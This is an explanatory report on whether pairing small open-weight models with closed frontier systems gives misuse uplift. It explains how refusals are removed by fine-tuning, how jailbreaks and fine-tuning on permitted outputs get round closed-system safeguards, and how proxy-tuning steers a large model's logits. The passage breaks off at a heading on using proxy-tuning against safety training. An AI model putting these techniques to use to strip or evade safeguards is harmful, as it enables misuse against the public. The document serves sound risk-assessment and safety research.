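# Do released small open-weight models give uplift against closed frontier systems?

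## Open weights, closed systems and what each lets a user do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and alter. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A closed system consists of a model and the safeguards its provider puts around it, and people can use it only through the provider's service. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 models are closed. Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are open-weight.

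Someone who wants to misuse AI could run a small open-weight model on a laptop alongside a subscription to a much stronger closed system, and the two together might enable more than either would alone. People debating whether to release weights usually focus on what the released model can do by itself. A small model may do little harm by itself, so releasing it looks safe. Experiments are needed to test whether combining the models adds to what a user can do, and interpreting the results takes some knowledge of how the models work and who controls which part of them.

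"Open-weight" also means less than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download a model often get little information about how the developer made it, but the finished model is what matters for misuse.

### How a model picks the next word

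A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more. These scores are the logits. A fixed formula then turns them into probabilities: raise the number e to the power of each logit, and divide each result by the sum of them all. In symbols, a token i with logit z_i gets the probability

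p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Given the text "She filled the kettle and put it on the", a model might assign a logit of 4 to the token "stove", 3 to "hob" and 1 to "table". If these were the only possible tokens, the exponentials of their logits would be about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by this total gives "stove" a probability of about 70.5%, "hob" 26% and "table" 3.5%. The software takes the most likely token or draws one at random in these proportions, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token, thousands of times for a long answer.

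The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. But adding 2 to the logit for "hob" alone raises its probability from 26% to 72%. Anyone who can edit the logits before a token is drawn can therefore change what a model writes without changing its weights.

A model refuses a request because its training raised the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", whenever the text resembles a harmful request. Like the model's other behavior, refusal is encoded in the weights, so people who have the weights can change it.

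### What a download permits

The main tool for changing an open-weight model is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. Most fine-tuning is mundane, such as a law firm training a model to draft letters in its house style. The same procedure can weaken or remove a model's refusals, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training, because the model already has its grammar and knowledge and only its behavior has to change. Developers plan for this. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) lists among the tests of Inkling a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, which would be pointless if the released model's refusals were sure to stay in place.

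Users who download a model can also read every logit at each step on their own machine and adjust any of them before sampling the next token. They do not need an account, and no provider logs their use or can cut them off. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall the copies.

### What a provider's service permits

A customer of a closed system sends requests and receives answers. Some services also return the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, or offer fine-tuning on the provider's machines and under the provider's rules. The provider keeps the weights and the full set of logits.

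Three kinds of safeguards limit what a customer can get from the model. Refusal training changes the model itself. Filters are separate programs, often small models, that check requests and answers. Account monitoring tracks a customer's behavior over many requests, so the provider can suspend people whose pattern of use looks dangerous even if each request passed.

Of these safeguards, only refusal training is built into the weights, and users can remove it by fine-tuning. Filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so Z.ai can protect the GLM models it hosts but not the copies that others run, as The Next Web points out in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

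Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that the next GLM model was released without meaningful safeguards. They were writing for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed system.

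Safeguards on closed systems can also fail. When the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards that work across many topics), as The Next Web also reports. But a provider can patch its service once it learns of a jailbreak. A measurement of a closed system may therefore not hold a month later, while a measurement of downloaded weights holds for as long as people keep the file.

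### Two meanings of "small"

Writers on this subject use "small" and "weak" almost interchangeably, and the two come apart in ways that change what an experiment shows.

A small model is one that a single person can run and fine-tune on one workstation, regardless of how large other models are. In late 2026 that means up to roughly 30 billion parameters, though this cutoff is a convention and slightly fuzzy. Memory sets the limit. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes and one with 70 billion takes up 140. Developers can reduce this by storing parameters at lower precision. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model of 26.4 billion parameters that fits in about 20 gigabytes because most of its weights use a four-bit format. Lower precision also lets an enthusiast run a 70-billion-parameter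 model on a good workstation, although fine-tuning one there is much harder.

In research that pairs two models, the "weak" model is whichever of the two is less capable. In many studies, it has 70 billion parameters. Such a model is weak compared with a leading closed system, but it is not small, and a finding about it does not automatically apply to a model that runs on a laptop.

Small models improve quickly, however, so an old weak model may be no better than a new small one. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months before. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Even allowing generously for that, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 or 2024 is probably a fair stand-in for a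 good small model today, at least in reasoning. It is a poorer stand-in for stored knowledge, which depends more on size.

Product names don't help identify small models. Inkling-Small is small only compared with the full Inkling, which has a trillion parameters. It has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. This design, called mixture-of-experts, sends each token through only part of the network. Speed depends on the number of active parameters, but memory use depends on the total, so Inkling-Small runs quickly but needs hardware that few individuals own.

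### Open and closed models in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models are closed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score, its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (max) ranks first of 74 models, with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second at its release in mid-November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

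How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back to the first day a public closed model had reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lags may be longer, since companies may have had private models at the same level earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 and compares the gap in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier.

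A lag of a few months can look much wider when measured in points. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Open models may have benefited from public test questions that had leaked into training data, or the new tests may simply be harder and leave more room at the top. The rebuild changed both the privacy and the difficulty of the tests, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. The gap also varies by test. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, but managed barely half the leader's score on scientific research workflows. Claude Fable 5.2, released after the rebuild, scored 65 points and widened the overall gap to 19.

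None of these open-weight leaders is small, however. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. A person with one workstation is choosing among a different group of models, which includes Inkling 2 Mini, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta released it in August 2026 as a model that can run on a single computer, as Dent (2026) reported in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. The scores of two of them, from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), give a sense of the distance:

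| Model | Access | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight, large | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight, large | 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed, low-cost | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | open-weight, small | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open-weight, small | 20 |

Despite its score of 20, Inkling 2 Mini can do a good deal. Thinking Machines staff ran it on a MacBook Pro during a flight, with no internet connection, and it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. The company reports that it resolves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. It is weaker on factual knowledge. The model runs its middle layers three times for each token, which improves its reasoning but does not let the weights hold more facts, and it answers factual questions about as well as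 other models of its size. It partly compensates by searching the web and using tools.

For ordinary work, price is no reason to prefer a small open-weight model. The closed GPT-6 Luna scores 28 at $0.15 per index task, while the open-weight Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 at $0.59 when Thinking Machines hosts it. People choose small open models for privacy, offline use or customization, and some choose them because nobody can stop them from removing the safeguards.

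That last group must choose between a compliant model and a more capable one. With its refusals removed, the small model on the workstation will attempt whatever its owner asks, but it will often fail at hard tasks. The closed system could do many of those tasks well, but its safeguards are meant to stop it from doing the dangerous ones. The question is whether a user can combine the two to get the closed system's ability with the open model's compliance.

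## What uplift against a closed system means

Uplift is the difference between what someone can achieve in two situations, usually with and without access to some AI. A claim about uplift is incomplete unless it specifies both situations. "This model gives a novice 20 points of uplift" could mean 20 points more than a novice with a search engine or, much more worryingly, 20 points more than a novice who already has last year's best model.

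Researchers have not settled on one definition of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept "not well defined". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some conflicting definitions. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while Britain's AI Safety Institute asks how bad actors could use AI to do harm. OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies an improvement, although access to AI sometimes leaves people no better off, or worse. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends stating the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison condition every time.

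Studies with human participants often compare a group that has AI with a control group that has only the internet. Keeping AI out of the control group is getting harder, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, because search engines now include AI and participants can open a chatbot at home. For the question here, the baseline has to be access to the closed system rather than to the internet alone, because someone who might pair a small open model with a closed system already has the closed system.

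### Three quantities

Let s(X) be the score a user reaches on some task with access to X. The uplift of the small model alone is

uplift alone = s(open) − s(neither)

where "neither" means the same user with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Debates about releasing weights are mostly about this number.

Combined uplift is what the two models allow together, less what the better of them allows alone:

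combined uplift = s(both) − max[s(open), s(closed)]

Here s(closed) is the score with the provider's safeguards running. A brilliant system that refuses the task may score close to zero.

It matters that the formula subtracts the larger of the two scores. Research on people working with AI makes the same comparison, and the results are sobering. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about a third of a standard deviation. So a pair of models that beats one of its members has not yet shown any combined uplift. (A negative result for a pair of models only means that the method of combining them was poor, since the user can always ignore one of them.)

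If the experimenter breaks a task into steps for the pair, a fair comparison also requires testing each model alone with the same steps. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) includes this test, and its best-known pair still succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone got much above 3%.

The third quantity is the marginal contribution of a new release:

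marginal contribution = best score with the release − best score without it

"Best" covers every model, and every combination of models, that the user can get hold of.

Combined uplift and marginal contribution can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that thousands of people have already downloaded open model A and a developer is about to release open model B.

| What the user has | Score out of 100 |
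|---|---|
| Closed system alone | 5 |
| Open model A alone | 20 |
| Open model B alone | 20 |
| A with the closed system | 50 |
| B with the closed system | 50 |
| A and B with the closed system | 50 |

The combined uplift of B and the closed system is large, at 50 − 20 = 30 points, but the marginal contribution of B is 50 − 50 = 0, because anyone with A could already reach 50. So a researcher who reports that the pair is dangerous and a developer who says that releasing B changes nothing are both right.

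Now suppose that B and the closed system together score 65 instead. B alone still scores 20, the same as A, but releasing B raises the score a user can reach by 15 points. A developer who tests only the model being released cannot tell these two cases apart.

### Marginal risk and its critics

The marginal contribution is a simple version of marginal risk, an idea that has shaped the debate over open weights since early 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models and existing technology such as web search. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be large.

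Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defenses already in place, presents evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenses could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six, though they stressed that incomplete did not mean wrong. When they applied the framework themselves, they found low marginal risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable marginal risk in sexualized images of real people made without their consent. The vulnerability finding is about models from early 2024 and is weak evidence about today's.

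By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) used a version of this approach to assess OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, comparing the model with open and closed models that people could already use.

Most of the criticism concerns the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the later baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each add 2 points add 20 in total, without anyone having to approve an increase of that size. A developer can also make any step look smaller by releasing more often,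 as a forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* points out. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, consider the problem worse for open weights. Unlike a closed model, a released open model can't be withdrawn, so it stays in the baseline for good. They call comparing each open release with the last one "a slippery slope".

This is a good objection to using marginal risk alone, but marginal risk is still useful, because someone deciding whether to release B needs to know what the release would change. A second comparison, against a fixed date, would show how much total risk has changed since then.

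Another objection comes from Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, they examined company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weak safeguards. They point out that this leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They rate the last condition "unlikely" to hold, citing the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

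Most marginal-risk assessments compare the open model with a closed one, but a user can also combine the two. The framework can account for this only if the analyst includes the closed system on both sides of the subtraction, as the formula for marginal contribution does. The same formula applies to closed releases. A stronger closed system can raise the score of every pair it belongs to, including pairs with open models that people downloaded years ago. An assessment made when an open model is released can therefore become outdated even if that model hasn't changed.

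The marginal contribution is also awkward when several models are interchangeable, because each model's contribution can be zero even though the user's score depends on having one of them. In the first version of the example, removing A alone or B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the user's score from 50 to 5, because only the closed system is left. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

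### Two directions

An open model can add to what a user gets from a closed system in two different ways. First, it can help the user get forbidden output from the closed system, for instance by serving as a practice target for attacks. In that case, a safeguard fails and the closed system writes the harmful answer.

The closed system can also help the open model. The user asks the closed system only for things it would give anyone, then uses the answers to make the open model more capable. The open model then writes the harmful answer, while every safeguard on the closed system works as designed.

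Combined uplift covers both directions. If the user trains the open model on the closed system's answers, the baseline s(open) must be the score of the model as downloaded. The improved model keeps working after the subscription ends, but using its score as the baseline would hide the uplift from that training.

People disagree about whether using permitted output in this way compromises the closed system. Jones and colleagues emphasize that the user never circumvents a safety mechanism, so even a perfectly aligned closed system could enable misuse without producing a malicious output. On this view, the system has not been compromised. Calling it a compromise also suggests that the provider could fix a flaw, but there may not be one to fix, because preventing this use would require refusing ordinary customers' questions.

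Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They call the technique an attack that partially circumvents the safeguards. Providers install safeguards to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and this technique lets those people obtain some of that ability.

The disagreement is about whether safeguards are meant to stop the closed system from writing certain things, which they have done, or to stop it from helping people do certain things, which they have not. Uplift concerns what people can do, so it should include this direction, even though "jailbreak" would be the wrong word for it. The distinction matters more for remedies, because a provider can patch a jailbreak, but a customer collecting permitted answers may look like any other customer. Kaunismaa and colleagues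 suggest vetting customers before giving them advanced scientific help, or having open-weight developers test for this kind of uplift before release, but concede that neither would fully work.

### Why attack success rate is a poor measure

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. The rate can include compliant answers that are wrong, so a rate of 90% does not necessarily mean a large uplift.

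*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a test that grades both a model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answer. By that standard, earlier automated graders had significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, because jailbreaks tended to make the models less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) put a number on the loss, counting only the cases in which the model did answer:

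jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

If a model gets 80% of questions right without safeguards and 40% right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 50%, even if the attack success rate is 100%.

Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, averaged over 28 jailbreaks, still outperformed an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. A high jailbreak success rate against a leading closed system is therefore more concerning than it was in 2024, but showing this requires measuring accuracy as well.

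Even accurate answers may provide no uplift. If the first page of search results already answers every test question, an attack can succeed every time without helping the user. Attack success rate doesn't reflect this because it leaves out s(neither).

The rate also depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. If an attack works 5% of the time, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends showing how success grows with the number of attempts, and reporting compliance, severity and cost separately. Rates from different studies are hard to compare without these details. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing results that aren't comparable.

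Grading for usefulness is the obvious alternative, but it is hard to do well. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in good technical answers to test whether automated graders would detect them. A grader that counted expected keywords detected 10.5% of the mistakes, and one that compared each part of an answer with reference answers detected 50.9%. When human experts compared pairs of answers, the keyword grader matched their preference 75% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer matched it 72% of the time.

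### Gap recovered

When a method improves a weak model, researchers often report how far it has moved toward a strong one. Gap recovered is the share of the difference that the method closes:

gap recovered = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

Burns and colleagues introduced the ratio in 2023 to study how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Kaunismaa and colleagues apply it to a weak model that learns from a strong one. If the weak model scores 2.0 before tuning and 2.8 after, and the strong model scores 4.0, the method has recovered 0.8 points of the 2.0-point gap, or 40%.

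The share of the gap that a tuned model recovers depends on which strong model the researcher chooses as the ceiling. The same tuned model could recover 50% of the gap with a ceiling of 3.6 but only 20% with a ceiling of 6.0. Kaunismaa and colleagues report 71.1% for a model tuned on answers from Claude Opus 4, but they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the ceiling. If Opus 4 is better at these tasks, as one would expect, the tuned model recovered a smaller share of the gap to Opus 4. On one task the reported figure was about 180%, which means the tuned model scored well above the ceiling.

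The ratio can also be misleading when the gap is small. If the weak model scores 3.8 and the strong one 4.0, a trivial improvement to 3.9 counts as closing 50% of the gap. If the weak model outscores the strong one, the ratio is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks such cases as invalid.

Gap recovered also differs from combined uplift because its ceiling is normally the strong model without its safeguards, which the user doesn't have. Combined uplift is measured from what the user can already do with the available systems. In the example with scores of 2.0, 2.8 and 4.0, suppose the closed system refuses the task and scores 0 for this user. The combined uplift is then 0.8 points, whatever ceiling the researcher picks.

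Danger can also grow while the percentage of the gap recovered stays constant. Suppose a method always recovers 40% of the gap between a weak model that scores 2.0 and the best closed model. When the best closed model scores 4.0, the tuned weak model reaches 2.8. When a later closed model scores 8.0, the tuned weak model reaches 4.4, which is higher than the earlier closed model's score.

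## Proxy-tuning: small models that shift a large model's next word

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes expensive hardware, and customers of a closed system can fine-tune its model only if the provider lets them. Proxy-tuning avoids both problems by leaving the large model's weights unchanged. The user fine-tunes a small model instead, measures how the tuning changed its logits, and applies the same change to the large model's logits as it generates text. If this worked perfectly on a closed system, the user would get the large model's ability with the small model's behavior, including how readily it answers requests.

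Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) developed proxy-tuning for ordinary customization. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, they used it to get large models to follow instructions, write code and answer trivia questions.

### The arithmetic

Proxy-tuning runs three models side by side: the large model, a small model, and a fine-tuned copy of the small model. All three read the same text and compute logits for the next token. The software then combines them:

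steered logits = large + (small tuned − small untuned)

It picks a token from the result in the usual way, and all three models continue from the longer text.

Suppose the text is the question "Why is the sea salty?" and the large model has only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. On the web, one question often follows another, so the large model leans toward writing a second question. Fine-tuning has taught the small model to answer. If "Why", "Rivers" and "Posted" were the only possible tokens, the logits might look like this:

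| | "Why" | "Rivers" | "Posted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, tuned | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, untuned | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Tuned minus untuned | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Large model, steered | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Before steering, the exponentials of the large model's logits are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so "Rivers" has a probability of 2.7 / 11.1, or 24%. After steering, they are about 4.5, 33.1 and 1, so the probability of "Rivers" rises to 33.1 / 38.6, or 86%, and the large model now starts to answer the question.

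Adding 2.5 to a token's logit multiplies its weight by about 12 before the weights are rescaled into probabilities that add up to 100%. Where the two small models give a token the same logit, the difference is zero and the large model's logit is unchanged. The method might therefore preserve the large model's knowledge, since ideally the small models change its logits only where tuning matters.

The same sum can be grouped differently, as Liu and colleagues point out:

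steered logits = small tuned + (large − small untuned)

Now the tuned small model supplies the base prediction, and the term in brackets is what the larger model's pretraining adds. In the example, that term is 0.5 for "Why", 0.5 for "Rivers" and 0 for "Posted". The tuned small model would have given "Rivers" 84% by itself, so the large model added only two percentage points. A steered model can therefore look impressive even when the small model could have done nearly as well alone.

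Two helpers of 7 billion parameters add only about 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. Users can scale the difference to make the steering stronger or weaker.

### Where the formula came from

Three years earlier, Liu, Sap and colleagues had used the formula in *DEXPERTS* (2021) to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned one helper on non-toxic comments (the "expert") and another on toxic ones (the "anti-expert"), then added the difference between their logits to GPT-2's. Without steering, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of harmless openings. Steering cut this to about 12%, and the smallest helpers worked as well as the largest.

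They also trained helpers on positive and negative film reviews. From neutral openings, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations about half the time. Adding the difference between the helpers raised this to 94%, and subtracting it lowered it to under 4%. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the helpers have learned, so a method for making text kinder can also make it nastier.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* while studying what models learn at each stage of training. One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favors a place as the answer but lacks the facts to pick the right one. The large pretrained model has the facts but may give the year instead, and combining the two produces the right city.

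Across three model families, steering achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy from a small tuned model to a large tuned one. GPT-4 did the grading, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model.

### How much of the large model's ability comes through

In Liu and colleagues' best-known result, helpers with 7 billion parameters closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned directly. That figure is an average over five measures. Their published scores imply that the method closed 53% of the gap on grade-school math, 65% on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, 97% in following instructions, and all of it in avoiding toxic text. When models answered the misconception questions in their own words, it closed 121%, because the steered model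 did better than Llama 2 Chat.

The low starting point also makes the method look better than it is. Untuned models are bad at responding to instructions of any kind, and the untuned 70B model solved only 9.6% of the math problems. By the same calculation, the tuned 7B model alone closes about 76% of the gap, so it accounts for most of the 88%.

Combined uplift is the improvement over the better of the two models, which is the tuned 7B model in all five experiments below. The last column shows how far steering moved the score from the tuned 7B model's toward that of a directly tuned 70B model.

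| Task | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, after training on trivia | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 95% |
| Math, after training on math | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 49% |
| Math, after instruction tuning | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 9% |
| Python problems from Stack Overflow | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | below zero |

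Proxy-tuning kept almost all of the large model's factual knowledge and some of its mathematical ability, but the large model added almost nothing on code. On the Stack Overflow problems, the small tuned model did better alone than with the large model.

The directly tuned 70B model beat the tuned 7B model by 20 points at writing functions, so size clearly helps when the large model is itself trained on code. This counts against Liu and colleagues' suspicion that larger-scale general pretraining stops helping once a small model has specialized in a subject. The difference between the tuned and untuned small models seems to lack what the large model would have learned from its own training on code.

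The trivia result is the most worrying one for misuse, because small models are weakest at stored knowledge, and steering passed on that part of the large model's ability best. However, trivia answers are only a few words long, and a long technical answer also needs reasoning, which steering passed on less well.

In the math problems, steering changed the probabilities of tokens to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, more than twice as much as those of tokens to the right, where it states the result. This fits the idea that the small models mostly supply an approach and a style.

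### Results on newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later replications have had mixed results. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging results, from four pairs of models tested on eleven benchmarks of text classification, question answering and simple inference. The table gives average accuracy, and "Improved version" is the paper's own refinement of the method.

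| Small and large model | Small, fully tuned | Large, untouched | Proxy-tuning | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 85.3 | 55.9 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 90.8 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| R1-Distill 14B and 32B | 90.8 | 79.3 | 87.5 | 92.5 |

In every pair, ordinary proxy-tuning did worse than the fully tuned small model alone, and with Qwen3 it also did worse than the untuned large model. This was a hard test for the method because none of the large models was much more than twice the size of the small model it was paired with, and the tuned small models already scored around 90%. Still, the results show that positive combined uplift can't be assumed.

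The improved version builds on earlier work that trains the helper with the large model's logits added to its own, so that the helper learns to correct the combination. This normally means requesting the large model's logits for every training example. Xie and colleagues replaced all but about 1.5% of those requests with a statistical estimate. Their version scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than the tuned small model in three model pairs and slightly lower in the fourth. They also report that it works on Qwen-Plus, a closed model from Alibaba, again on ordinary language tasks.

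The method works better on reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained to reason at length, to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times larger and had no such training. The small model alone averaged 33.1 across six math, science and code benchmarks, the large one 35.0, and the combination 42.5. The combination beat both models on every benchmark, though it beat the small model by only 0.4 points on one of the math competitions.

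That is a combined uplift of 7.5 points from a helper that runs easily on a laptop. The steered model still scored well below two 32B models trained directly for reasoning, which averaged 51.7 and 60.2.

The gains were smaller when the large model could already reason. Steering with a different small model raised a 32B reasoning model's score from 45.8 to 47.5 on one year's problems from a math competition, and from 35.0 to 37.9 on the next year's. Providers have already trained leading closed models heavily, so a small model can do little to improve their reasoning. It could mainly change how often they refuse to answer.

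Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments in *RAST* on Qwen2.5-32B, using helpers of three sizes. These helpers had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The share of the gap recovered ranged from 7.7% to 104.8% across benchmarks and helpers. The smallest helper did worst, partly because its original training had used a different prompt format.

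Here too, the percentage of the gap recovered makes the combination look better than it is. On a set of 500 math problems, an untuned 32B model steered by a 14B helper scored 80.7, recovering 95% of the gap between the untuned model and a 32B model trained directly with reinforcement learning. The helper alone scored 78.2, so the uplift over the helper was 2.5 points. Across the six benchmarks, that uplift ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points.

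### Why a small model's changes carry over at all

Ouyang and colleagues offer one explanation for why a change in a small model's logits can suit a model many times its size: reinforcement learning changes very little. They took solutions written by a 32B model after reinforcement learning and checked, token by token, whether the model before that training would have made the same choice. It would have more than 95% of the time. Many of the exceptions were tokens that begin a change of approach or a check of earlier work, such as "instead" or "let's check". A small model can learn when to check its work even if it isn't good at solving the problems.

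Steering reproduces a directly tuned large model exactly if tuning would have shifted the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small models do, or by a fixed multiple of those amounts. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) states this condition for a harmless application, correcting "predictions" of past events. A model asked for such predictions may have read about the outcome during training, which makes its forecasts look better than they are. Steering can push the model toward what it would have written without that knowledge, and the helpers could be as crude as trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it.

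In practice, the condition holds only roughly, and it may fail when the models differ too much. A 7B helper recovered 94% of the gap for a 14B model on the 500 math problems but only 82% for the 32B model. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a large difference in ability may hinder the transfer. However, one of their other benchmarks showed the opposite pattern, and Zhang and colleagues got good results with a much smaller helper. The difference between a workstation model and a leading closed system in late 2026 is larger than in any of these experiments, so any estimate of how well steering would work between them is a guess.

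Differences between model generations seem to matter less. *Proxy OPD* (2026) describes a related method that trains the large model using the changes that training made in a small one. Changes learned by Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter one, and changes from the older Qwen2.5 family also improved a Qwen3 model. An old small model may therefore stay useful when a new large model comes out. This method needs the large model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed system.

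### Turning the method against safety training

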